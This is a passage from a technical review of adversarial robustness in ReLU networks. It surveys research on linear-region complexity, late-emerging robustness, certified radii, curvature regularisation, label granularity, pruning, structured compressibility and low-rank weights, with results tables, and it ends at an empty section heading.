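Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 1. The classifier g(x) = 1 − 100x labels both correctly. It has one linear region, no curvature and two classes, so it's as simple as a classifier can be on all three measures. Its margin at the positive example is 1, but a perturbation of 0.01 reduces that margin to 0.

Another classifier also starts at 1, but its slope alternates between −1 and −3 every 0.01. It has 100 linear pieces between the two examples, yet it reaches zero at 0.5, halfway between them. No classifier can be more robust at both points. Fitting many points with few pieces may even require steep slopes. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the boundary with the fewest pieces even when it had a much smaller margin.

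*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), an early theoretical paper, suggested that more flexible classifiers would be more robust on two-class problems. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adding layers to a shallow network improved robustness, but adding them to an already deep one made little difference, and none of the networks was really robust.

### Counting kinks near the data

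A ReLU network bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. In a network with many inputs, these bends form surfaces that separate the linear regions. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely these surfaces fill the space around the data. They add independent Gaussian noise to every neuron's offset, which spreads each surface over a range of positions. They divide the expected area of the surfaces inside a small ball around an input by the ball's volume, and take the limit as the ball shrinks. The network's local complexity is the average of this density over the data.

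For a network with one hidden neuron, v·ReLU(wx − β), the local complexity at x is the density of kinks there, which equals |w| times the noisy offset's probability density at wx. With w = 1, β = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, that is about 4 kinks per unit length at x = 0.5 and 0.04 at x = 0.8. The slope depends on the output weight v, but the local complexity does not. At x = 0.8, changing v from 1 to 1,000 raises the slope from 1 to 1,000 and leaves the local complexity the same.

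Patel and Montúfar's main theorem on robustness takes this into account. They define total variation as the average length of the score's gradient over the data. Leaving out correction terms that are often small, they prove that

total variation ≤ (C / (L·c)) × local complexity,

where L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that follows any hidden layer. In the one-neuron example, C is |v|. Few kinks near the data therefore imply gentle average slopes only if the later layers don't amplify much.

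A network can have gentle slopes on average and still not be robust. For networks with one-dimensional input, Patel and Montúfar prove that there are no adversarial examples near a point if total variation is small enough relative to the margin and the local density of the data. When the input has many dimensions, an average over the data is much less informative about the steepest path away from one image. Patel and Montúfar also remark that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples, but that could be gradient masking instead of robustness.

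Another of their theorems connects local complexity to low-dimensional features. The local rank of a layer is the number of directions in which its values can change when the input moves slightly. If the neurons' gradients are bounded, local complexity is at most a constant times the sum, over layers, of the square root of the local rank. A network with low-dimensional features therefore has few kinks near the data, but it may still be easy to attack. Min and Vidal's class-average network has only two neurons and at most four linear regions, but it was the most fragile of the four networks they inspired.

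The theorems hold for any ReLU network that meets their conditions, but they don't describe how training changes local complexity. In an experiment on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while robustness rose. Patel and Montúfar caution that their bound may not fully explain this, because C also changes during training and the relationship can be more complicated in other settings.

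Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, had already suggested that training changes the distribution of linear regions more than their number, and that this might affect robustness. His experiments compared sensitivity with the gap between training and test accuracy, not with how often attacks succeeded.

### Robustness that appears late in training

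In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported the late change that Patel and Montúfar set out to explain. They kept training networks on unaltered data long after test accuracy had stopped improving. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy. They saw the same delay in fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, and a small language model.

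To measure local complexity, Humayun and colleagues place 50 points around each image, a short step forwards and backwards along each of 25 perpendicular directions. They then count the neurons that are on at some points and off at others. The count usually falls at first, then rises until the network fits the training data, and later falls again. In the last phase, which they call region migration, the kinks move away from the data and gather around the decision boundary. Region migration always began before the late robustness appeared.

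Their attack may have been too weak. The smallest ℓ∞ limit was 0.03, or about 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. Even the most robust model that Bunzel took from RobustBench loses 18 percentage points at 8/255, so it would be surprising if ordinary training nearly closed the gap. Long training also tends to raise the network's confidence, which can mask gradients. Outside MNIST, PGD took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting value, less than the largest limit of 0.20.

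*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and still found that robustness emerged as local complexity fell. Gradient masking is therefore probably not the whole explanation. However, the perturbations were small. They were limited to 0.03 on MNIST, a tenth of the usual 0.3, and to 0.01 and 0.001 in attacks on the word representations of two language models.

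Humayun and colleagues intervened on several aspects of training, but their results don't establish that the moving regions cause the robustness, because each intervention also changes much else about the network. Wider or deeper networks and more training data made late robustness appear earlier, while random labels delayed region migration. Batch normalisation, which pulls kinks towards the training data, prevented late robustness or delayed it considerably. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why migration happens so late.

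Fahradyan and colleagues intervened more directly. They noticed that a few hidden values grow far larger than the rest at about the time the regions migrate. One very large value can move a layer's output far from every point where a neuron in the next layer switches, provided that each neuron gives that value enough weight. They prove this for fully connected networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

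A further test was to set the largest values to zero in trained networks. In a small vision transformer, removing the top four raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Removing four random values had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the large values keep kinks away from the data. It's weaker evidence that distant kinks make the network robust, because accuracy without an attack also dropped, from 71.9% to 59.4%. Removing values that the later layers depend on could make predictions unstable for other reasons.

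### Enlarging linear regions to obtain a certificate

Large linear regions are useful for proving robustness, because inside a region the network is an ordinary linear classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turn this into a certificate that requires two distances. One is the distance from x to the edge of its region. Within the region, the input to neuron j is an affine function v_j·x + a_j, so the distance to the edge in the ℓp norm is

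d_B = the minimum over hidden neurons of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q,

where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. The other, d_D, is the distance at which the region's affine function would change the prediction if it continued for ever. If d_B is smaller, no perturbation shorter than d_B can change the prediction. If d_D is smaller, the nearest adversarial example lies inside the region and d_D is exactly its distance.

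The earlier three-neuron network illustrates both cases. At the input (1, 0), the neuron h_3 = ReLU(x_2 − 0.01) switches on after a move of 0.01, so d_B is 0.01. The affine function x_1 − 0.2 reaches zero at a distance of 0.8, so d_D is 0.8. The certificate is therefore only 0.01, although the true distance to the boundary is 0.53. Now suppose training moves the kinks of both h_2 and h_3 to x_2 = 0.9. Then d_B is 0.9 and d_D is still 0.8, so the certificate is exactly the true distance, 0.8. That distance has increased from 0.53 because the two neurons no longer lower the score within 0.8 of the input.

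Ordinary training produces regions too small for useful certificates. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances and d_D counts as negative for a misclassified example. In practice they average over several of the nearest kinks and boundaries, which speeds up training. After training, they could calculate the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for a share of test inputs that varied between datasets and reached 99% on one of them.

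Both terms are necessary. Without the d_D term, a network could have huge regions and steep slopes, like the straight line with slope −100. When Croce and colleagues penalised only the distance to the decision boundary, they couldn't prove good guarantees. Networks that had only adversarial training often had no useful certificate either, even though they resist attacks in practice. Large regions can therefore make robustness easier to prove even when they don't create it.

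### The curvature argument

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, start from a second-order approximation of the loss,

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the prediction flips when the loss has risen by c, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. A perturbation of ℓ2 length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c gives the shortest perturbation that could succeed:

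a = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

This is a lower bound under the approximation, and it is exact when the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature. With c = 1, it gives:

| Gradient length | Curvature ν | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 |

For a given gradient, lower curvature makes the network more robust. But the loss with no curvature and a steep gradient is the easiest of the five to attack. In the last row, the gradient is nearly zero, yet strong curvature limits the tolerance to 0.28. An attacker who looked only at the gradient would greatly underestimate how vulnerable the network is.

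Inside a linear region, the scores of a ReLU network have no curvature, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients at two points a short distance apart, which also captures changes in gradient between regions. By this measure, fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced its curvature. It also left strong attacks only slightly more effective than simple ones. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.0% under a one-step attack and 56.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% before fine-tuning.

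### Does lower curvature cause the robustness?

Adversarial training changes many things at once, so the drop in curvature could have been a by-product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, called CURE, adds the squared difference between the gradients at x and at a nearby point in the direction of the one-step attack. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was as follows:

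| Network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The trade-off was lower accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 94.6% to 83.1% for the larger network. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered accuracy under attack only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking. However, these tests came before AutoAttack, so 41.1% is best treated as an upper bound, and it is far below what the most robust models now achieve.

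Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works by reducing curvature. But their penalty can also reduce the gradient. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this normalised curvature.

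To reduce it, they replaced the ReLU with a smooth function,

(1/β) · log((1 + exp(βx))/2),

which approaches a ReLU when β is large and the straight line x/2 when β is small. Training adjusts β in each layer and penalises large values. They also limited how much each layer could stretch its input. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with ℓ2 PGD attacks of length 0.2, come close to a controlled comparison:

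| Training | Average gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | **25** | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | **8.0** | 64 | 77.0% | **45.0%** |

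Reducing curvature by a factor of four without reducing the gradient added less than two percentage points. Penalising the gradient added 22 points, although it also reduced curvature. Once the gradient was small, reducing curvature further added 4.6 points. CURE more than halved the gradient, which probably accounts for much of its benefit. Low curvature therefore seems to help mainly when the gradient is also small.

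The comparison covers only small perturbations, since 0.2 is well below the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training was also mild, with three PGD steps and a limit of 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues came within about two points of it without generating adversarial examples, but stronger adversarial training might have widened the gap. However, PGD should be more reliable on the low-curvature networks than on the others, because gradients guide an attacker better when curvature is low.

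### Fewer classes to separate

A ten-class network has more boundaries than a two-class one, so an attacker has more ways to cause an error. Comparing their robust accuracies directly would therefore favour the two-class network even if its one boundary were no better placed. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by giving every network the same test. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and trained networks with two to ten labels. The two-label network learned only "dog" and "other", while the rest learned finer divisions of "other". An attack counted as successful only if it turned a dog into something else or something else into a dog.

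All the networks were ResNet-18s trained adversarially with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Robust accuracy, averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, fell as the number of labels rose. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were significantly more robust. With ordinary training and no attack, finer labels improved accuracy slightly.

Only the labels changed, so they caused the difference in robustness, at least under the attack used. This doesn't prove that a simpler boundary is responsible. Adversarial training also trains the ten-label network to resist attacks across the boundary between cats and aeroplanes, which the test doesn't measure, and this may leave it less able to resist attacks across the boundary around dogs.

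Li and colleagues found the opposite in their work on feature averaging, where networks trained with ten labels were more robust than networks trained with two. They used ordinary training and split the classes into two groups of five, whereas Qian and colleagues used adversarial training and separated one class from the rest. Detailed labels may improve robustness when nothing else discourages a network from averaging features, but may reduce it when adversarial training already does. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the training method and the grouping separately.

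Qian and colleagues also built a ten-class classifier from ten adversarially trained two-class networks, choosing the class whose network gave the highest score. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD changed as follows:

| Architecture | Perturbation | One ten-class network | Ten two-class networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 47.4% | **55.4%** |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 61.5% | **63.5%** |
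| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | **44.4%** |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.9% | **44.7%** |

They designed attacks for the combined system, which makes the comparison fairer than many. One attacked each two-class network separately, and another treated all ten as a single differentiable model. In the ℓ2 test on ResNet-18, the two attacks together succeeded on 3,645 of the 10,000 test images, only four more than the stronger attack alone. The gradients of the ten networks pointed in quite different directions, so a perturbation that fooled one often had little effect on the others.

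Even so, the gains for the larger networks are only one or two percentage points, so a stronger attack could erase them. Under a different attack, the combined ResNet-50 was slightly less robust than the single network to ℓ∞ perturbations. The combined system also needs ten times as many networks. Among other ways of dividing the task, training a network for every pair of classes greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, and a two-level hierarchy had poor robustness.

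## Does pruning or compressing a network make it more robust?

Engineers often set 90% or more of a trained network's weights to zero so that it fits on a phone or other small device, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs may hardly change. The effect on robustness is harder to predict, because a perturbation can move the scores of two equally sparse networks by very different amounts, depending on which weights are zero and how large the others become.

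### Pruning and retraining

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the smallest weights of a trained network to zero, on the assumption that they matter least, and then retrains the others to compensate for their removal. Many versions repeat these two steps. For example, removing a third of the remaining weights in each of six rounds leaves about 9% of them.

Guo and colleagues found that pruning a linear classifier helped against ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks. They then pruned four ordinarily trained deep networks: LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, and a 14-layer convolutional network and a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. As these networks became sparser, both accuracy under the one-step ℓ∞ attack and the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary rose. Beyond some level of sparsity, which varied between networks, both fell.

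To see how far robustness could fall, they tested two very sparse networks that were already available online, along with the dense originals:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | **1.39** |
| | 98.21% | **38.2%** | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | **78.9%** | **2.72** |
| | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning made LeNet-5 less robust on both measures, and the ℓ2 distance fell by more than a third. LeNet-300-100 became more robust to the ℓ∞ attack and less robust to the ℓ2 attack. In the other experiments, robustness sometimes dropped sharply before ordinary accuracy did, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop pruning.

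These experiments date from 2018, before AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ attacks were the one-step attack and a randomised version of it. The ℓ2 attacks were DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for a small perturbation. DeepFool failed against the ResNets on some images, even though it has no limit on perturbation size. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so part of the measured improvement may not be real. Guo and colleagues mention two other groups who tested pruned networks at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions.

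### A theorem about random deletion

Guo and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about ReLU networks. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to keep each weight in the hidden layers, and layer j deletes each of its weights with probability α_j. Let K be the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. Averaged over all the coin tosses,

average K ≤ c · (1 − η),

where c is a product of norms of the full weight matrices and η increases with every α_j. The bound therefore falls as the network becomes sparser, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

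But it may barely fall. In the proof, η comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is off, in which case the scores no longer depend on the input. In LeNet-300-100, 30,000 weights feed that layer. If each has a 90% chance of being deleted, the chance that all of them are deleted is about one in 10^1,373. The proof also counts neurons that are off because the neurons feeding them are off, but this adds very little at 90% sparsity.

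The theorem also covers random deletion, whereas magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. If the weights in a matrix have a Gaussian distribution, deleting a random 90% of them reduces the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to about 32% of its original value. Deleting the smallest 90% reduces it only to 66%, and retraining then changes the remaining weights.

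Even a much smaller Lipschitz constant wouldn't guarantee robustness, because the theorem doesn't cover the margin, which could shrink just as much. The claim that moderate pruning improves robustness therefore depends on the experiments.

### Pruning adversarially trained networks

Networks with ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy to preserve at the usual perturbation limits, so it is more practical to ask how much of an adversarially trained network one can remove. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness. Fifteen prune after training, five prune during it, and six first search for a promising sparse subnetwork and then, in most cases, train it from scratch.

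The methods also differ in how they choose which weights to delete. HYDRA gives every weight an importance score, trains the scores on adversarial examples, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. HARP does much the same but also learns how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird deletes small weights throughout training and restores others where the gradient of the loss is largest. TwinRep writes every weight as the product of two trainable numbers, which has an effect similar to weight decay and makes many weights small enough to delete.

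Only nine of the 26 original evaluations used AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues therefore produced 168 pruned networks with the available code and tested them all with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Where the original papers had relied on PGD, their figures for similar networks on CIFAR-10 were between 1.7 and 6.4 percentage points higher. The following robust accuracies are for a selection of methods that remove individual weights from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

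| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.7% | **45.5%** |
| FlyingBird | **46.5%** | **46.1%** | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| TwinRep | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |

On ResNet-18 and VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, the best method beat plain magnitude pruning by 7 to 15 points. Much of this advantage may come from removing a different share of the weights from each layer. LAMP, a rule that sets these shares from the sizes of the weights without extra training, recovered almost half of the 15-point gap on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity. Five of the ten specialised methods did worse than LAMP there, and three did worse than plain magnitude pruning. Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results of two of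 those three, so those two might rank higher with better settings.

The ranking also depends on the size of the perturbation. Under an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, HARP was the most robust of the top three methods for small perturbations, FlyingBird was usually best near 8/255, and HYDRA was best for larger ones. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed had a robust accuracy of 23.4% when pruned with HARP and 21.4% with HYDRA.

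Even the good methods rarely made a network more robust than it was before pruning. For five methods that prune after training, the benchmark includes the dense networks they started from. On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights reduced robust accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of method and architecture. HARP's ResNet-18, for example, fell from 49.5% to 45.4%. The exception was HYDRA's VGG16, which rose from 42.8% to 43.8%.

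Increases were more common on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, where HARP's ResNet-18 rose from 42.1% to 46.0% with 95% of the weights removed. But these pruned networks also had a second round of adversarial training, which could account for some of the increase. Piras and colleagues rely less on the SVHN results because they had to adapt several methods to that dataset and sometimes failed to train the networks.

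### Where the zeros are

Pruning individual weights leaves scattered zeros, which save little time on ordinary hardware. Removing a whole neuron, or a whole filter in a convolutional layer, leaves a smaller matrix that any computer can process faster, but it tends to reduce robustness more. With 90% removed, HARP's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 41.6% after filter pruning and 45.4% after pruning individual weights, although TwinRep did slightly better with filter pruning.

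The pattern of zeros in a layer's weights can affect how much the layer stretches a perturbation. Consider a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, whose weight matrix has one row per neuron. The most it can stretch an ℓ2 perturbation is the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value. The most it can stretch an ℓ∞ perturbation is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the examples below, the signs of the weights make all the non-zero rows perpendicular.

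| Weights | Number of non-zero weights | Frobenius norm | Most ℓ2 stretching | Most ℓ∞ stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 everywhere | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| ±0.5, four in every row | 400 | 10 | 1 | **2** |
| ±0.5, filling four rows | 400 | 10 | **5** | **50** |
| ±0.1, filling four rows | 400 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The second and third layers are equally sparse and have the same Frobenius norm. But scattering the non-zero weights makes the layer five times less sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations than the dense layer, while concentrating them in four neurons makes it five times more sensitive. Concentrating them also raises the largest singular value from 1 to 5, because the same Frobenius norm now comes from four equal singular values instead of a hundred.

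The last layer is the dense layer with 96 neurons deleted and the others unchanged. It stretches perturbations no more than the dense layer did. Deleting neurons cannot increase either kind of stretching, and setting singular values to zero cannot increase the ℓ2 kind. After neuron pruning, a layer becomes more sensitive only if its remaining weights grow, for example when retraining enlarges them to recover lost accuracy.

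### Structured compressibility

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory of whole networks. They call a list of numbers (q, k, ε)-compressible if, when all but the k largest in absolute value are set to zero, the ℓq norm of the discarded numbers is at most ε times the ℓq norm of the whole list. With q = 1, this means the discarded numbers make up at most a fraction ε of the list's sum of absolute values.

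The definition measures neuron compressibility when applied to the sums of absolute weights in each row, and this is high when a few neurons dominate the layer. It can also be applied to the singular values to measure spectral compressibility, which is high when the matrix is close to low rank. Both are forms of structured compressibility, and neither requires any weight to be exactly zero.

A second number, the spread β, describes how unequal the k largest values are. The smallest of them is (1 − β) times the largest. When k is 2, the values outside the k largest make up one seventh of the total in both (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1), but the first list has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of zero.

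The main theorem about single layers follows in a few steps. Suppose a matrix W with h rows and h columns has a largest singular value σ_1. Each of the k largest singular values is at least (1 − β)σ_1, so together they are at least k(1 − β)σ_1. They also hold a share 1 − ε of the total, and the total is at most √h times the Frobenius norm. Therefore

σ_1 ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

The bound rises as k falls. The corresponding bound for neurons and ℓ∞ perturbations also rises when fewer neurons dominate, but falls when each neuron's weights are sparse, as in the second row of the table.

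A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the singular value itself rises. In the layer with four equal singular values, ε and β are both zero, so the bound is 10/4 × 10 = 25, while the true value is 5. The Frobenius norm is also always an upper bound, and here it is tighter, at 10.

A lower bound in the appendix is more useful for this argument:

σ_1 ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

In the example, the bound gives exactly 5. So at a fixed Frobenius norm, concentrating nearly all the weight in a few singular values must make the layer stretch some inputs more. With 100 neurons, "nearly all" means more than 90% of the total, because the bound is uninformative otherwise.

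To bound a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the upper bounds for its layers, then reduce the product when the strongest directions of neighbouring layers are poorly aligned. If the first layer amplifies a perturbation in a direction that the second layer doesn't respond to, the amplification has no effect on the scores. In an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, the resulting bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the extra loss that attacks caused, but it was roughly ten times too large.

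The theory also leaves out the margin. The strong directions might amplify the difference between classes as much as they amplify the attack, in which case robustness wouldn't change. The theory therefore gives a plausible mechanism, but the claim that compressibility makes networks less robust rests on experiments.

### Experiments on compressible networks

In their first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST. They made the layer more compressible by penalizing the sum of its singular values, and rescaled its weights after every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty increased.

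They also looked at what the attacks did inside the network. With a stronger penalty, the perturbations lined up more closely with the strongest singular directions and changed the hidden layer more, relative to the size of its response to the original image. The strong directions therefore amplified the attack more than the image, which partly addresses the concern about the margin.

Larger networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In fully connected networks with a fixed Frobenius norm, robustness fell both when a penalty concentrated the weights in a few neurons and when each weight matrix was a product of two thin matrices, which limits its rank. A ResNet-18 was trained with ordinary weight decay instead of the fixed norm, and with a penalty that ignores the overall size of the weights. Its robustness rose slightly at first and then fell. The pattern was the same under AutoAttack and under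 the gradient-free Square Attack alone, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN, with a penalty that concentrated the weights in fewer neurons. The ℓ∞ limit was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The appendix gives exact figures for both models.

| Penalty strength | ViT, no attack | ViT, under attack | Swin, no attack | Swin, under attack |
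|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | **38.3%** | 88.9% | **38.4%** |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Some of ViT's decline could reflect a worse classifier overall, but Swin lost 30 points of robust accuracy while losing only 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy.

Robustness also fell when the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with the same kind of penalty and tested it on ImageNet. CLIP matches images with written descriptions, so it can classify images without training on the specific classes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen part was, the less robust the new classifier was. Adversarial training made networks more robust at every level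 of compressibility, but robustness still tended to fall as compressibility rose.

Universal perturbations test the mechanism more specifically. A layer's strongest directions are the same for every input, so if they cause the weakness, one perturbation should work on many images. Barsbey and colleagues compared two ways of making a fully connected network more sensitive. One concentrated the weights in fewer neurons at a fixed Frobenius norm, and the other increased the norm without concentrating the weights. Both made the network more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only concentration made it more vulnerable to universal ones. Results were similar for a ResNet-18.

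This is the best evidence that concentration itself is harmful, since a general increase in sensitivity would have affected both kinds of attack in both cases. However, the universal attack was a variant of the one-step method, and a stronger universal attack might have found weaknesses in the networks with larger weights too.

Compressibility still helps if a network will be heavily pruned. Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one of them also trained to be compressible. The compressible network kept much more of its ordinary and robust accuracy when they removed many filters. Before pruning, though, it never did better than the other network.

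Two changes suggested by the theory made pruning less harmful. One removes a different number of filters from each layer, so that every layer loses the same share ε, and the other trains the network to have a smaller spread among its largest filters. The first resembles the layer-by-layer choices that helped HARP and LAMP. In the paper's measurements, networks pruned with HARP had less ℓ∞ stretching than networks pruned uniformly, although HARP doesn't aim for this. The paper calls the benefits of adversarial pruning over magnitude pruning marginal. That is fair for the middle of the benchmark, but the best methods beat plain magnitude pruning by 7 to 15 points.

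### Low-rank weights

The evidence on low rank was mixed from the start. Langenberg and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, used penalties to make weight matrices sparser and lower in rank. This improved robustness, but less than adversarial training did, and they concluded that sparsity and low rank couldn't fully explain why adversarial training works.

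*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested the connection between rank and robustness by changing the rank of the weight matrices. One procedure pushed them towards low rank late in training, and another pushed them towards high rank. Low rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, offer an explanation for cases in which low rank does harm. Low-rank training keeps each weight matrix as a product of small factors, which saves memory throughout training. With fewer parameters available, they argue, some singular values grow very large to maintain accuracy. Their method keeps all the non-zero singular values of a layer within a narrow band around their root-mean-square value. The results below are for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with a one-step attack of size 0.006, or about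 1.5/255:

| Training | Parameters removed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Simple low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Low-rank, nearly equal singular values | 50% | **91.2%** | **52.1%** |
| Low-rank, exactly equal singular values | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Simple low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Low-rank, nearly equal singular values | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
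| Low-rank, exactly equal singular values | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Controlling the singular values clearly helped, and at 50% one version beat the full network. But the theory doesn't predict that nearly equal values would work better at 50% and exactly equal values at 80%. The one-step attack is also too weak to show how much of the advantage would remain under AutoAttack.

The theory uses the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. It limits how much a layer can enlarge a perturbation relative to the size of its input. Like the certified radius, it doesn't change when we multiply all the weights by a constant. But we can't infer much about the margin from it. It can also be large because of one very small singular value, which doesn't necessarily help an attacker.

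Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, apply a similar explanation to networks with individual weights removed. They argue that moderate sparsity improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but that extreme sparsity harms robustness by raising the condition number. Unlike Savostianova and colleagues, they include singular values of zero when calculating the condition number, so it is infinite for any matrix below full rank. The layer above with four singular values of 5 therefore has a condition number of 1 under Savostianova and colleagues' definition and infinity under theirs. The layer with four weights in every row has a condition number of 1 under both, even though 96% of its weights are zero.

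Their theorem states that the condition number is at least half the Lipschitz constant divided by the norm of the weights. This inequality allows the condition number to be large when the Lipschitz constant is small, so it doesn't show that a large condition number makes a network sensitive.

Their results are nevertheless good. They pruned adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and added a penalty equal to the sum, over layers, of the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm plus a small constant. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 54.1% with 90% of the weights removed, and from 45.6% to 53.5% with 95% removed.

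Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the lower condition numbers they measured, but the penalty doesn't target the condition number. Halving every weight in a layer reduces the penalty without changing the condition number. The gain may come from stronger control of weight size. A comparison with stronger weight decay would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the results disagree

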